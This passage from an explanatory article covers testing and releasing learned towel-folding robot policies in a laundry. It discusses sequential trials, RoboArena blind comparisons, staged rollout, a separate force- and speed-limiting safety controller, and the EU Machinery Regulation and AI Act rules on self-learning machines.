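If the versions are equally good, the score has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20, no matter how long the trial continues. If their true success rates are 90% and 85%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 550 pairs on average. A big improvement would take far fewer pairs, and staff could stop early without weakening the conclusion.

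When a team has several versions of a policy to compare, Badithela and colleagues' method chooses which to run next and stops comparing two versions once it has determined which is better. It needed up to half as many real trials as other methods with similar guarantees, and ranked a set of towel-folding policies in about 200 trials. It can also use a video model's predictions to plan the trials. Bad predictions may waste trials, but they don't raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the limit the team set.

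### Blind comparisons in RoboArena

People who know which version is new may judge it differently, and a team that chooses its own test tasks may pick ones its policy handles well. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce both problems by spreading the testing across seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm and cameras.

For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. Because evaluators choose their own scenes, the tests cover far more situations than a fixed list would.

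The first results covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The blind comparisons matched the ranking from all these attempts better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. Evaluators often preferred one of two policies with the same progress score, for example because it moved faster or more confidently, so a laundry that records only success would lose this information.

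Rankings can agree well even when some of the places in them are uncertain. Badithela and colleagues analysed 5,106 evaluations of the seven policies and could separate the bottom two from the rest, but could not order the top five with 90% confidence. The usual Bradley–Terry rankings still ordered all seven, and the order changed as more data arrived.

The project has since grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 attempts in the data release of July 17, 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a third-party listing. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that as the project grew, some volunteer teams didn't finish the evaluations they had accepted, and that the leaderboard now marks policies with few trials.

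RoboArena's freedom also makes it hard to change one thing at a time, as Atreya and colleagues and *RoboColosseum* (2026) both point out. RoboArena can show which policy people prefer overall, but not whether thicker towels or a new lamp caused the difference. *RoboDojo* (2026) controls the conditions more tightly. Its software replays a stored layout before each real trial so that every policy starts from the same arrangement, and three people score each video without knowing which policy it shows. The laundry could combine the two approaches by using matched towels for half its trials and whatever arrives in the baskets for the rest.

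### Releasing a new version in stages

Even RoboArena doesn't send a new policy straight to its evaluators. Atreya and colleagues first check that the policy's inputs and outputs have the right format. A specially trained person then runs it on a few tasks, ready to intervene, much like the test driver of a self-driving car. The laundry could use a similar procedure:

1. The new version attempts 100 staged folds based on past failures, including grasps inside the corner, slippery towels and heavy bath sheets. The old version attempts the same 100. Training never uses these attempts.
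2. Two robots make 25 ordinary folds each while an employee stands within reach of the stop button. If the new version has a fault that spoils one fold in 20, these 50 folds have a 92% chance of showing it at least once.
3. All 20 robots switch between the two versions at random, and employees judge the folds without knowing which version made them. Every robot runs both versions, so a robot with worn grippers can't make one version look worse.
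4. The trial ends when one version's running score reaches 20 or after 1,500 folds. Any unexpected contact with a person ends it immediately. Staff write these rules down before they see any results.
5. If the new version wins and no serious type of failure has become more common, 18 robots adopt it. The other two keep the old version for a week as a comparison.

The count for each type of failure matters because an updated policy can have a new problem even when its success rate rises, as happened in the drawer experiment.

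The staged failures will become a worse test over time, because engineers who keep choosing whichever version does best on the same 100 folds will end up selecting versions that suit the quirks of those folds. Atreya and colleagues warn of a similar problem with any measure that becomes a target. The laundry could replace ten of the folds each month and reserve another 20 for testing before major releases.

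Testing also limits how often the laundry can release a policy. The five steps take two or three days before the final week of comparison, so the laundry can retrain every night but release a new version only about twice a week. If it tested every night's version, some would pass by luck. Out of 20 versions that are no better than the old one, a test at the 5% significance level will on average approve one. Fleets that update their policy every few minutes can't test each version this way. They could freeze one version a day for a proper trial, but the versions in between would reach working robots with little more than automatic checks.

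Every robot should store the previous policy, together with the camera and control settings it needs, so that staff can switch versions between folds without waiting for a download. The bad version's attempts stay in the log after a rollback, though. If employees wrongly passed some of its folds, the next training run may reproduce the fault. Because the log records the policy version, engineers can set those attempts aside until someone has checked them.

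### Limits that training cannot change

Trials can't show that a rare injury won't happen. If 1,000 folds pass without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000. The laundry would take almost three years to do a million folds, and even if none caused an injury, the rate could still be as high as about three per million, or about one injury a year. Limits on what the robot can physically do therefore have to work even when the policy is wrong.

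These limits belong in a separate controller between the policy and the motors. The policy sends a movement command, and the controller scales it down or blocks it if the movement would exceed the permitted force or speed or bring the robot too close to someone. The stop button should stop the robot without going through the policy or the network. Coroiu and colleagues divide such protections into those that prevent dangerous contact and those that reduce its effects. They cite ISO 10218-2, an international standard that calls for built-in safety features, such as power and force limits, in robots that work alongside people.

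Feedback from people should not be able to loosen these limits, because most of it rewards neat, fast folds. A robot that slows down whenever somebody walks past looks worse on video. Employees also can't see force, and in the labelling study by Lyu and colleagues, most people with an ordinary screen overlooked it. If training could raise the speed limit, good ratings for a faster robot would push it up, though even thousands of them would contain almost no evidence about what happens when the robot hits a hand.

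Feedback can safely make the limits stricter. If staff complain that a robot comes too close at one metre, the laundry could immediately raise the minimum distance to 1.5 metres. Reducing it below one metre should require an engineer to repeat the risk assessment. Coroiu and colleagues note that fixed rules can't adapt to the person nearby and that protection has to be balanced against performance. A learned policy can adapt to some extent within the limits, for example by slowing down sooner near someone who seems nervous.

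The controller's records help testers compare versions of a policy. If version 41 reaches the force limit twice a day and version 42 reaches it 30 times, version 42 depends more on the controller to keep it safe, even if it folds better. But fixed limits don't cover every hazard. The robot that closed a laptop on a pair of scissors could have done so slowly and gently, so mistakes of that kind need separate tests.

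### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 20, 2027, makes part of this separation a legal requirement. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may be able to change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

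The regulation also requires that, where software performs a safety function, the machine can record data about its safety-related decisions. This data must remain available for a year, and a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. These rules cover much less than the laundry's training log does and don't require video of every fold.

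Article 15 of the AI Act (2024/1689) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A folding policy with no safety function may not count as high-risk, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safety controller separate. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so manufacturers need to confirm which date and wording now apply.

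The hidden rumples in the laundry could create such a loop. Turning over a random sample of towels before each release would be a sensible precaution, whether or not the law requires it.
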